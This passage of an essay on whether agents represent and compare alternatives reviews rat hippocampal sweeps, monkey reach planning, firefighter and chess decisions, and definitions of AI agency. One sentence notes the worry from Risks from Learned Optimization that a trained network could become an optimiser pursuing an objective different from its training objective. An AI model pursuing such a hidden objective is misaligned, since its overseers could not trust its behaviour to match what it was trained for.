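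Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found firing of this kind in rats standing at a fork. Johnson's dissertation, *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008), describes the experiments in detail. One maze had four T-junctions in a row, with food on one side after the last. The correct turns stayed the same throughout a session but changed from day to day. After a wrong turn at the last junction, the rat had to travel more than three metres before it could try again. The other maze had a single junction, and a low or high tone on each lap indicated whether the food was on the left or the right.

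The recordings covered 237 cells in three rats, with 33 to 72 cells in each of four sessions. While a rat paused at the important junction, the decoded position moved away from the rat's actual location and swept down one arm, then the other. Sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average, and 0.63 occurred per second at the junction. They went ahead of the rat and into one arm at a time. The decoded position sometimes went left while the rat moved right, so the sweeps didn't just follow the rat's movements. Sweeps also occurred when a rat had taken the wrong arm and failed to hear the sound it expected. The decoded position then ran on towards the feeder or back towards the other arm.

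So around the time of the decision, the rat's brain represents an arm that the rat does not enter. This is more than information that an outside examiner could recover, because the relevant cells become active. But the recordings don't show the rat giving either arm a score, so it falls short of enumeration.

Many sweeps also fade before they reach the food. Johnson argues that they could still be useful if the rat has already learned the value of the place where the sweep stops. The rat would then resemble a chess program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the position it reaches. That would count as comparing partial alternatives. To test this, Johnson proposed recording during sweeps from the brain areas that receive the hippocampus's signals.

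The rats averaged only 0.7 sweeps per lap, which is a problem for any claim that they examine both arms before every choice. One rat averaged 0.21, so if each sweep covers one arm, it can have examined both on at most about one lap in ten. Yet it chose correctly on 93 per cent of laps. That rat was using the maze with the tones and may have learned which tone meant which side. The researchers had data from only 33 cells in that session, so they may also have missed some sweeps.

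Practice changed the sweeps as one would expect if they help with decisions. In the maze with four junctions, the sweeps at first went down both arms. As the rats got used to the day's correct turns, sweeps into the unrewarded arm became rarer, and later there were fewer sweeps of any kind. The rats also spent less time at the last junction. In the maze where the tone changed from lap to lap, sweeps continued in both directions and the pauses did not get shorter.

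*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports a similar pattern, in which animals look back and forth between options when outcomes are close in value or the rules have changed, and stop when a simple procedure such as "turn left at this cue" is enough. A practised rat might then rely on stored scores or a fixed rule. It would still choose well, but the other arm might play no part in its decision.

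### Left, right, left, right

A rat's brain can represent both arms of a forked maze while the rat is running. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats. The rats ran up the central arm of a maze, sometimes at about 50 centimetres per second, and had to choose left or right with no signal indicating which was correct.

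While a rat is moving, electrical activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a rhythm called *theta*. Kay and colleagues found that cells for the left arm could fire on one cycle and cells for the right arm on the next. The first half of each cycle tended to represent where the rat was, and the second half where it might go. When the alternation was fully regular, the sequence was therefore "here, left, here, right".

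Kay and colleagues counted any run of at least four alternating cycles. Some such runs will occur by chance, just as four tosses of a coin alternate perfectly one time in eight, so they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times and counted the runs again. Only 0.34 per cent of the shuffled versions contained as much alternation as the real data. Of the 141 runs they found, 93 were also individually unlikely to have arisen by chance. However, the alternation appeared in only 8 to 9 per cent of the samples of cell pairs, and it wasn't always perfect, as Nautilus reported in *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures*.

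Cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when a rat was approaching the fork than when it was coming back from it, which is consistent with a role in choosing. But the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would take. Kay and colleagues note that their rats were still learning the maze, so fully trained rats might differ.

Another of their results suggests that the alternation may not be a shortlist of actions. Many place cells fire more when the rat is heading one way along an arm than the other. The decoded direction sometimes switched between the rat's actual heading and the opposite one, as often as every half cycle, even while the rat was running. A rat running towards a fork presumably doesn't consider, several times a second, whether to turn round. The evidence for this switching is weaker, since only 767 of 12,147 such runs were individually unlikely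 to be due to chance, although that total was higher than in every shuffled version of the data.

*Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* interprets these patterns more as representations of possibilities in general than as forecasts of what the animal will experience. If this is right, the hippocampus regularly represents things the rat won't do, whether or not the rat is comparing them.

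### Does the rat use it?

The alternation could still be part of how the rat chooses, even though it doesn't predict the turn. The searching fruit-and-cliff program evaluates left and then right, and someone who saw only which moves it evaluated couldn't tell which one it would return. The same would be true of a rat that considered both arms equally. Finding a later step that depends on the alternating activity would show that the rat uses it.

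Some activity in the hippocampus does predict the choice, but on a slower timescale. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of rats in a similar maze, found that more than a third of the hippocampal cells fired differently on left and right journeys. About a fifth of the cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in decisions, did too. Activity in both areas predicted the current choice well above chance, even on the stretch the two journeys share.

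The same study found that, within single theta cycles, the hippocampus represented the alternatives while the accompanying prefrontal activity predicted the upcoming choice. This is what one would expect if the hippocampus supplied options and the prefrontal cortex selected among them. But the finding is only a correlation, and the prefrontal cortex may also represent the alternatives to some extent. Robinson and Brandon (2021), in *Skipping ahead*, describe both areas as representing future paths on alternating theta cycles.

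Other studies have found activity that matches the route an animal goes on to take. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* examined rats waiting in a box before going to one of three wells of sand. Many cells active in the box fired again in the arena, particularly along the paths the rats took. *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* (Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues, 2026) found that hippocampal activity differed between overlapping routes in mice that chose their own routes in search of water. Both results link the hippocampus to the route taken, but neither is evidence that the animal considered a different one.

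Neural activity that represents a path could guide an animal even when the animal avoids that path. When a rat rests, its place cells can replay a route much faster than the rat runs it. In one of Johnson's examples, they covered a maze in 0.22 seconds that takes 10 to 12 seconds to run. Researchers have found replay of the path a rat is about to take, but also of a place the rat avoids because it once got a shock there. The second case resembles Drescher's agent at the cliff, which avoids going left because it has computed that it would fall. Counting how often the animal does what its hippocampus represents would miss this kind of guidance.

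Damaging the hippocampus is a more direct test. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, did this in rats that had to find a reward each time it moved. The damaged rats chose less accurately. Undamaged rats looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards, but the damaged rats did not.

The hippocampus therefore matters both for choosing well in such tasks and for hesitating at the right times. But damaging it removes the rat's place cells along with any sweeps, so the rat may choose badly because it has lost its map. A more precise test would suppress only the hippocampal activity that corresponds to the left arm, as it occurs, and check whether the rat's choices change as its experience of that arm would predict. This would be like erasing one planned route in the Sokoban network.

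### Two reaches at once

In monkeys, researchers have looked for alternatives in the *dorsal premotor cortex*, which is more directly involved in movement and helps to prepare arm reaches. Many of its cells have a preferred direction and fire most when the monkey is preparing to reach that way.

Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, showed monkeys two possible targets and only later gave a cue that identified the correct one. Before the cue, 43 per cent of the task-active cells with a preferred direction fired if either target lay near that direction. Together, the cells carried signals for both reaches at once. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes how, after the cue, the signal for the correct reach grew stronger and the other died down.

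If the monkeys held both signals at once, they represented a reach they would not make, and the two reaches competed until one was selected. But the signals represented the directions of the reaches, not their outcomes, so they are closest to stored scores.

However, Cisek and Kalaska used single electrodes and averaged each cell's activity over many trials to reduce noise. The average can show two plans even if the monkey never has more than one at a time. Suppose a "right" cell fires 40 times a second when the monkey plans to reach right, 10 times when it plans to reach left, and 15 times when it plans to reach up or down. A "left" cell has the same rates with left and right swapped. The table shows what an experimenter would find before the cue, over ten trials with targets on the left and right.

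| What the monkey does | Average rate, right cell | Average rate, left cell | Trials with right cell above 15 | Trials with left cell above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds both plans on every trial, with each cell firing 25 times a second | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Plans right on five trials and left on five | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Plans right on nine trials and left on one | 37 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

The averages in the first two rows are identical, although the monkey in the second row never has two plans. Cisek and Kalaska knew about this problem and checked how often each cell's activity was above its typical level for targets off to the side (15 here). This check separates the first two rows, because if a monkey guesses evenly, each cell's activity is above 15 on only half the trials.

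The check can fail if the monkey has a favourite target, as in the third row. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, repeated the analysis, which excludes cells whose preferred directions don't match between one-target and two-target trials. In the example, it excludes the left cell because that cell fires less with targets on the left and right (13) than with targets above and below (15). The remaining cell, the right one, fires above 15 on nine trials out of ten and looks very like a cell in a monkey with two plans. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey that makes one plan at a time but nearly always starts with the same target, the analysis wrongly indicated two plans.

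### One trial at a time

Recording many cells at once removes the need to average across trials. If the right cell fires 40 times a second and the left cell 10 times on the same trial, the monkey is planning to reach right. If both fire 25 times a second, it may be planning both reaches. Dekleva and colleagues recorded more than a hundred cells at a time in each of two monkeys. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen and then disappeared, and a cue usually showed which was correct before the monkey could move.

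The researchers summarised the cells' activity at each moment in ten numbers. They compared these with the patterns from trials with only one target and calculated an index from 0 (one plan) to 1 (two plans). To check that the index could detect two plans, they simulated activity that contained both. The table gives the share of activity with an index above 0.2 during the period before the cue when no target was on the screen.

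| | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials with one target | 3% | 1% |
| Real trials with two targets | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated trials with two plans at once | 84% | 87% |

The real trials with two targets look almost the same as those with one. The monkeys also had the kind of bias that misleads the older analysis. On average, they planned for their preferred target of a pair about 75 per cent of the time, and in one session 88 per cent of the early activity for a left-right pair indicated a reach to the right. The preferences changed between sessions, so they are unlikely to be explained by some reaches being physically easier.

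About a tenth of trials had no cue, and on these the early plan largely predicted which target the monkey would choose. When there was a cue, the monkeys reacted faster if they were already planning the correct reach. They still chose the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of trials. In more than nine-tenths of those errors, they either kept their first plan despite the cue or switched to the correct plan and then switched back. A monkey's reach can therefore be the first option it prepares rather than one it selects by comparing options.

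On a trial where the monkey plans a rightward reach throughout, the leftward reach leaves no detectable trace in the premotor cortex. On other trials, the monkey plans one reach and then the other. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* also used recordings of many cells to follow such changes on individual trials. A monkey that changes its plan has represented both reaches, though one after the other. It need not have compared them, because a new cue can lead it to replace a plan without any comparison.

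It seems unlikely that the monkeys in this experiment alternated between plans as quickly as the rats' place cells alternate between arms. Dekleva and colleagues smoothed the activity over roughly 150 milliseconds, slightly longer than one theta cycle. That would have blended most of such a fast alternation into something that looked like two plans at once, and they would have found a much higher index.

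Their results are strong evidence that these two monkeys usually had one plan at a time, and that averaged data can't rule this out for other monkeys. They don't establish that Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys did the same. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier, because the monkeys had nothing to memorise and plenty of time, and suggest that monkeys might learn to hold two plans after very long training. Premotor cortex might also sometimes settle into an intermediate state from which the monkey can easily switch to either reach, which would not be two plans in the usual sense. The three researchers had accepted the older view two years earlier, when they and two colleagues wrote in *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* (Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2016) that this area appears to represent all possible actions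 simultaneously. Recording many cells at once in the original task would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

A single plan in premotor cortex also doesn't show whether the monkey compares its options elsewhere. *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* (2019) found decision-related activity there only when the monkeys knew which response went with which stimulus. The study gives the example of someone who chooses a pair of boots on a shop's website before going to the shop. They may compare a dozen pairs online without planning to reach for any of them, and at the shelf they need to prepare only one reach.

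## People who consider one option or none

Researchers can ask people, unlike rats or monkeys, what they considered before they acted. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein set out to ask firefighters. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first fire chief he met warned him that the interview would be short. "I don't make decisions," the chief said, adding that he just followed protocol.

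Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who had worked as firefighters for an average of 23 years. Most had been in charge of deciding where to send people and equipment at a fire. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident from start to finish. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed at each stage, what else they could have done, and how they had settled on an action.

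The researchers counted a "decision point" wherever the commander could have taken a different course, and found 156 of them in 32 incidents. Commanders usually couldn't think of an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. The researchers therefore defined decision points by what was possible, as one would with a state space, rather than by what the commander had considered.

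| How the commander arrived at the action | All decision points | Those from the pumping station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation, or remembered a similar one | 127 | 10 |
| Compared options | 18 | 8 |
| Put together a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 | 4 |

Commanders compared options at 18 decision points, fewer than 12 per cent of the total, though elsewhere in the study the count is 16. Nearly half of the comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Without that fire, the share falls to 7.5 per cent.

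Klein and colleagues called their explanation *recognition-primed decision*. A commander recognises a situation as typical, which brings to mind what to expect and what people normally do. The commander may imagine how the usual action would play out, then go ahead with it, adjust it, or reject it and consider the next one. According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience can make the first option a person considers a plausible one.

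Commanders sometimes acted without predicting much. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was strangely hot and quiet. He didn't know what was going on and hadn't worked out what would happen if they stayed, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

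### Imagining one action and comparing several

In another incident, a driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool, but the commander noticed that the roof supports had already snapped. He pictured his crew pushing the roof off, turning the driver and supporting his back as they lifted him. He imagined this at least twice, found no problem, and gave the order. He worked out the consequences of this action in detail, but the study doesn't mention him imagining any other.

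A commander on a highway overpass went through four options in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. The usual harness fastens at the front, so his crew would have had to turn her over, which was dangerous. Fastening it at the back would have strained her spine. A rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckles easily from behind.

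This commander extrapolated the consequences of actions he would not take, as Yudkowsky says a decision algorithm must. But he never compared one option with another. He checked each against a standard (whether it would hold her safely) and stopped when one passed. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*.

The same procedure can explain both rescues. Suppose that each option that comes to mind has a probability $q$ of being good enough, regardless of the others. The number of options a commander considers is then, on average,

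$$\frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.8, the commander considers 1.25 options on average, and four times out of five he imagines only the action he takes. The procedure would examine alternatives if the first idea failed, but it usually returns an output without representing any other.

Satisficing can miss better options. The ladder belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it and fell, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realised that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. Comparing the four options more carefully would not have helped, because the rope wasn't among them.

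### How far to trust the interviews

Thirteen of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interview, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would code the same decision point the same way. People can also be wrong about their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that experimental subjects often don't know what influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, not why they had acted.

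The interviewers probably didn't suggest the answer to the officers. They had expected commanders to compare two options at a time and asked about comparisons first, but the officers insisted they hadn't made any.

But a fast comparison might leave no memory. Cells in a rat's hippocampus can alternate between representing two paths about eight times a second, and if something similar happened in a commander's brain, he might still say that he had simply known what to do. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experienced commanders seldom *deliberate* between options, but much weaker evidence that nothing in their brains compares them. Klein and colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm support for their model.

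The 12 per cent figure also depends on what counts as a decision point. Commanders had more than one option in mind at only 28 of the 156 decision points, but they compared options at 16 of those 28, or 57 per cent.

### Where the first option comes from

Simon (1973) reported that chess players seldom consider more than two or three moves in a position, although about 35 are usually legal. Most possible actions, such as Aaronson's jump in a clown suit, never come to mind. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that people looking for options don't try to list everything they could do, which would include standing on their heads and buying seven cans of tomatoes.

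People who consider so few options need them to be good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that the first move a chess player thinks of tends to be good. Johnson and Raab, in *Take The First* (2003), found that strategies that produced fewer options led handball players to better and more consistent decisions. A player who has a good idea straight away has less reason to look for another, so this doesn't mean that thinking of more options makes decisions worse.

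More recent chess studies suggest that the advantage of the first idea depends on skill. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players, some of them grandmasters. The players came up with about three moves per position, and move quality fell from the first to the third. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players who were weaker on average. Players had 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice.

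These players generated 2.2 moves on average and chose their first in only 37.3 per cent of cases. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones. Raab and colleagues had also predicted that stronger players would generate fewer moves, but higher-rated players tended to generate more. The instructions asked for further moves, so we can't tell from the study how many these players would consider in a real game. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that "take the first" describes everyone who is fairly good at something.

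In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people use stored scores to bring a few options to mind, then evaluate those options for the present situation. In one experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid moist food, seeds and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every food that had occurred to them.

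Participants rated 66 per cent of the listed foods above average for how much they liked them in general, but only 49 per cent above average for someone with these restrictions. Of the foods they chose, 85 per cent were above average for someone with the restrictions. People seem to have thought of their favourite foods first and then checked them against the doctor's orders.

Morris and colleagues then taught participants new scores, randomly assigning each month between 1 and 12 points. Participants next had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task to which the points were irrelevant. High-scoring months still came to mind more often. The effect was small, with each point raising the odds by about 3 per cent in the first of these experiments. Among the months that came to mind, points had no detectable effect on which one a participant chose. The very worst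 months also came to mind more often than this pattern would predict, so high value isn't the only thing that brings a month to mind.

A simulation by Morris and colleagues shows why such a division of labour might be useful. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Performing an action takes 25 units, evaluating one takes 1, and looking up stored scores takes none. If the agent evaluates everything, it performs the best action once. If it relies entirely on stored scores, it performs 41 actions, many of them mediocre. If it evaluates five promising candidates each time, it performs 34 actions and chooses them better. The agent earned the most reward by evaluating between 2 and 12 candidates, unless the stored scores were always right, in which case evaluation only wasted time.

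Yudkowsky's description fits the second stage fairly well, because people work out how several foods would suit the patient and eat one. Aaronson's objection applies to the first stage, where people exclude nearly every dinner without this calculation. A model of human choice that starts from a given list of options leaves out the first stage.

### Habits and the devaluation test

Stored scores can also determine the action itself. Psychologists use the *devaluation test* to find out whether they do. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of it away from the lever. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

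If the rat now presses less than a rat that still wants the food, it must be using the knowledge that the lever leads to that food. Experience of pressing without reward can't explain the difference, because neither rat gets any food. If the first rat presses just as much as the other, it is acting out of habit, like the delivery driver who kept going to M after the fee had dropped.

*Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* describes a version for people. Participants learn which response to each picture earns points. The researchers then tell them that some of the outcomes now lose points. When the pictures appear again, participants should withhold the responses that lead to those outcomes, but they sometimes respond anyway.

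A rat could pass this test without comparing options, by predicting only what the lever will produce. Similarly, the ape in McCarthy's experiment could pass by predicting the result of a single push.

### A choice that planners and habit learners repeat differently

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to detect planning and habit in the same person. On each of 201 trials, a participant chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and B did the reverse. (The colours here are only labels.) Each screen offered two more options, whose chances of paying out drifted slowly during the experiment.

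Suppose a participant chooses A, gets the unlikely blue screen and wins there. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever has paid off, becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner works out where each symbol leads. If the win raises its estimate for the best blue option from 0.5 to 0.7, while the best pink option stays at 0.5, the symbols are worth

$$A: 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56, \qquad B: 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

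This learner should switch to B, although it has just won after choosing A. The two kinds of learner disagree only after an unlikely screen:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Likely screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Likely screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
| Unlikely screen, win | More likely to repeat A | Less likely to repeat A |
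| Unlikely screen, no win | Less likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |

The 17 participants showed both patterns. In the best-fitting model, a weighted mixture of the two, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Researchers have since used the task widely, often to measure how habitual a person is.

That use now looks doubtful. When Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave participants more detailed instructions, the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. A person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can appear to mix planning with habit learning, and *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a summary of the same research, reports ample evidence that participants misunderstand the task. Conversely,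 Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under some conditions.

Participants may also know how the task works without using that knowledge. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs of this knowledge in how people moved a computer mouse, even when their choices looked model-free. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task hardly rewarded planning, so participants may have had little reason to do it. The 61 per cent is therefore better read as describing behaviour in one experiment than as an estimate of how much human choice is habit.

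Some choices may fit neither category. Momennejad (2017) examined the *successor representation*, in which a person stores predictions of what usually follows an action, but not the action's total value. On the delivery map, a driver at L might remember that going to M usually means going on to Q, and add up the current fees when choosing. If the fee from M to Q drops from 50 to 10, the driver's total for M immediately drops from 105 to 65, so the driver goes to N, which is worth 100.

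If the road from M to Q closes instead, the remembered route still adds up to 105, so the driver goes to M. The best remaining route from there is worth only 90, counted from L. In two experiments, people likewise adjusted quickly to new rewards but poorly to new sequences of events. Someone who chooses this way uses consequences without searching for them.

### Players who learn to look further ahead

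If experts only recognised good actions, practice would not have to make them look further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, using a game like noughts and crosses in which two players each try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program scores positions by simple features, follows the most promising lines of play, drops poor ones and sometimes omits a feature. *Planning depth* is the length of the best line it finds.

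Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained 90 rating points from the first session to the last. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less, while the players' judgement of positions got slightly worse. Among 1,000 people who played on their phones, both depth and judgement improved with practice.

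These numbers come from a model, so they are only as reliable as the model is similar to what people do. Versions of the model without a search predicted players' moves less well. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model examined broadly matched those the players looked at. But the typical estimate, four to six moves, is higher than players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, and that its later moves are only loosely planned.

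The results are compatible with Klein's. Planning depth measures how far someone looks along a line of play, not how many first moves they consider, and the commander at the crashed car looked several steps ahead while considering only one option. The four-in-a-row players also had an opponent to anticipate, time to think, and much less experience, about a hundred games rather than 23 years. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the study as an important contribution to an open debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

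*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes searching a tree of possible decisions as the main framework for modelling human planning. The amount of search varies a great deal. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* concludes that beginners look ahead quickly and not very far.

### When is it worth thinking further?

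Suppose that more thought has a probability $p$ of changing someone's action, that the change would bring a gain $g$, and that the thinking costs $c$. It is worth continuing if

$$pg > c$$

A commander who has a one-in-ten chance of finding a plan that saves 20 minutes gains two minutes on average by searching for it. The search is worthwhile only if it takes less than two minutes. Klein and colleagues judged that every second mattered at 61 per cent of the decision points they studied. A stored answer is best when the situation is familiar and delay is harmful, while search is more useful when the situation has changed or a mistake would be hard to undo.

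People seem to follow roughly this rule. When van Opheusden and colleagues made their program stop once further search was unlikely to change its move, it could partly predict how long players would think. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, the model that best matched people's first attempts searched exactly as many steps ahead as the puzzle required. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) found that the demands of the environment also affect how much people rely on planning rather than repeating what has worked.

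Nobody can calculate $p$ and $g$ exactly before every choice, because the calculation would take time and someone would have to decide whether it was worth doing. A learned signal can replace this calculation and work in less time. For the officer in the burning house, the signal was a mismatch between what he expected and what he noticed, though he only had time to leave.

The fire at the pumping station didn't match any the fire chiefs had dealt with before. They argued fiercely for two days over what to do, then took a third day off just to plan. They put the fire out largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size and saw immediately what to do.

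## Whether agent-like behaviour shows an inner search

An observer could not have told whether the consultants at the pumping station had compared several plans or recognised the right one at once. Researchers who study AI systems have the same problem, and they disagree about whether it matters. Some define an agent by its internal workings and others by its behaviour.

### Definitions that look inside

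*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a well-known definition of the first kind. It calls a system an optimiser if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The route planner qualifies because it searches the roads on its map for a route to the goal. A thermostat stores a target temperature, but it does not qualify because it never computes what would happen if it left the heater off. The baker's pricing program does not qualify either, although it always gives the best price.

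Trained networks are harder to classify because training selects for good outputs, which a network may produce by searching or in some other way. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network that becomes an optimiser during training might have a different objective from the one it was trained on. The Sokoban network extends paths and drops blocked ones, which looks like search. But it doesn't seem to measure the paths' length, so it is unclear what objective the search would use.

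Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat the features of agency as matters of degree. Their list of capacities includes representing the available behaviours, assigning expected values to them, and selecting one by its value or by some other criterion. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light and avoids immediate threats, so they are willing to call it an agent with a low profile. On this view, comparing options makes something more of an agent but isn't required for agency.

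### Judging a system by what it does

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, leave the inside of the system out of account. They compare two ways of describing its behaviour. A *device* description gives an output for each input, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An *agent* description gives a goal, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting", and predicts that the system will mostly do what serves it. If the observer begins by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

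$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it.

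| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer has available. When the triangle changed balloons halfway, the agent description did much better than the device description if it allowed for changes of goal, and worse if it didn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they want to know how useful it is for a particular observer to call something an agent.

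The method can't detect a search. The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves themselves, so there need not have been any program inside it. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network in AlphaGo, a go-playing program. The network plays well even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short, so a purely reactive system can be a strong candidate for an agent description.

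In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one two-way choice, every description of it is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal can't make it shorter. The approach also considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe might pass for an agent that wants to stop the water.

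Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe. They contrast it with a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

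$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two numbers swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent by this definition.

The mouse can pass without comparing the two sides. The baker's program also passes, at least if someone updates $b$ when customers become more sensitive to price. When $b$ rises from 20 to 30, the program lowers the price from £3 to £2 without evaluating either price. Kenton and colleagues themselves use a firm setting a price as an example of an agent.

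Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent. If an engineer replaced its heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished network has fixed weights and usually won't adapt, but retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

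| | Inner search by an explicit objective | Agent or device description | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | About equally good | Only together with its designers |
| Route planner | Yes | Agent, if the observer sees trips to many destinations | Yes, once it has a corrected map |
| Policy network | Depends on what it learned | Agent, for AlphaGo's network | Usually only together with its training |

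A frozen language model doesn't clearly belong in the last row, because a user can tell it that an action now has a different effect. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the adaptation test under the name "functional agency", which avoids any claim about what the system experiences.

Abram Demski's 2019 distinction between *selection* and *control* accounts for much of this disagreement. In selection, a process can try an option, score it and discard it, as the planner does with roads on its map. In control, each action takes effect in the world, and the process can't go back and try another. The thermostat and the cart's controller are both examples of control. People call both selection and control "optimisation" because both can bring about a narrow range of results.

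Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, while the behavioural definitions also cover control. A system can do both. For example, a self-driving car controls its position and may use selection on a map to decide where to turn. Training selects among possible settings of a network's weights, but the resulting network might only do control. Good control is therefore weak evidence that the controller selects among options.

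### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

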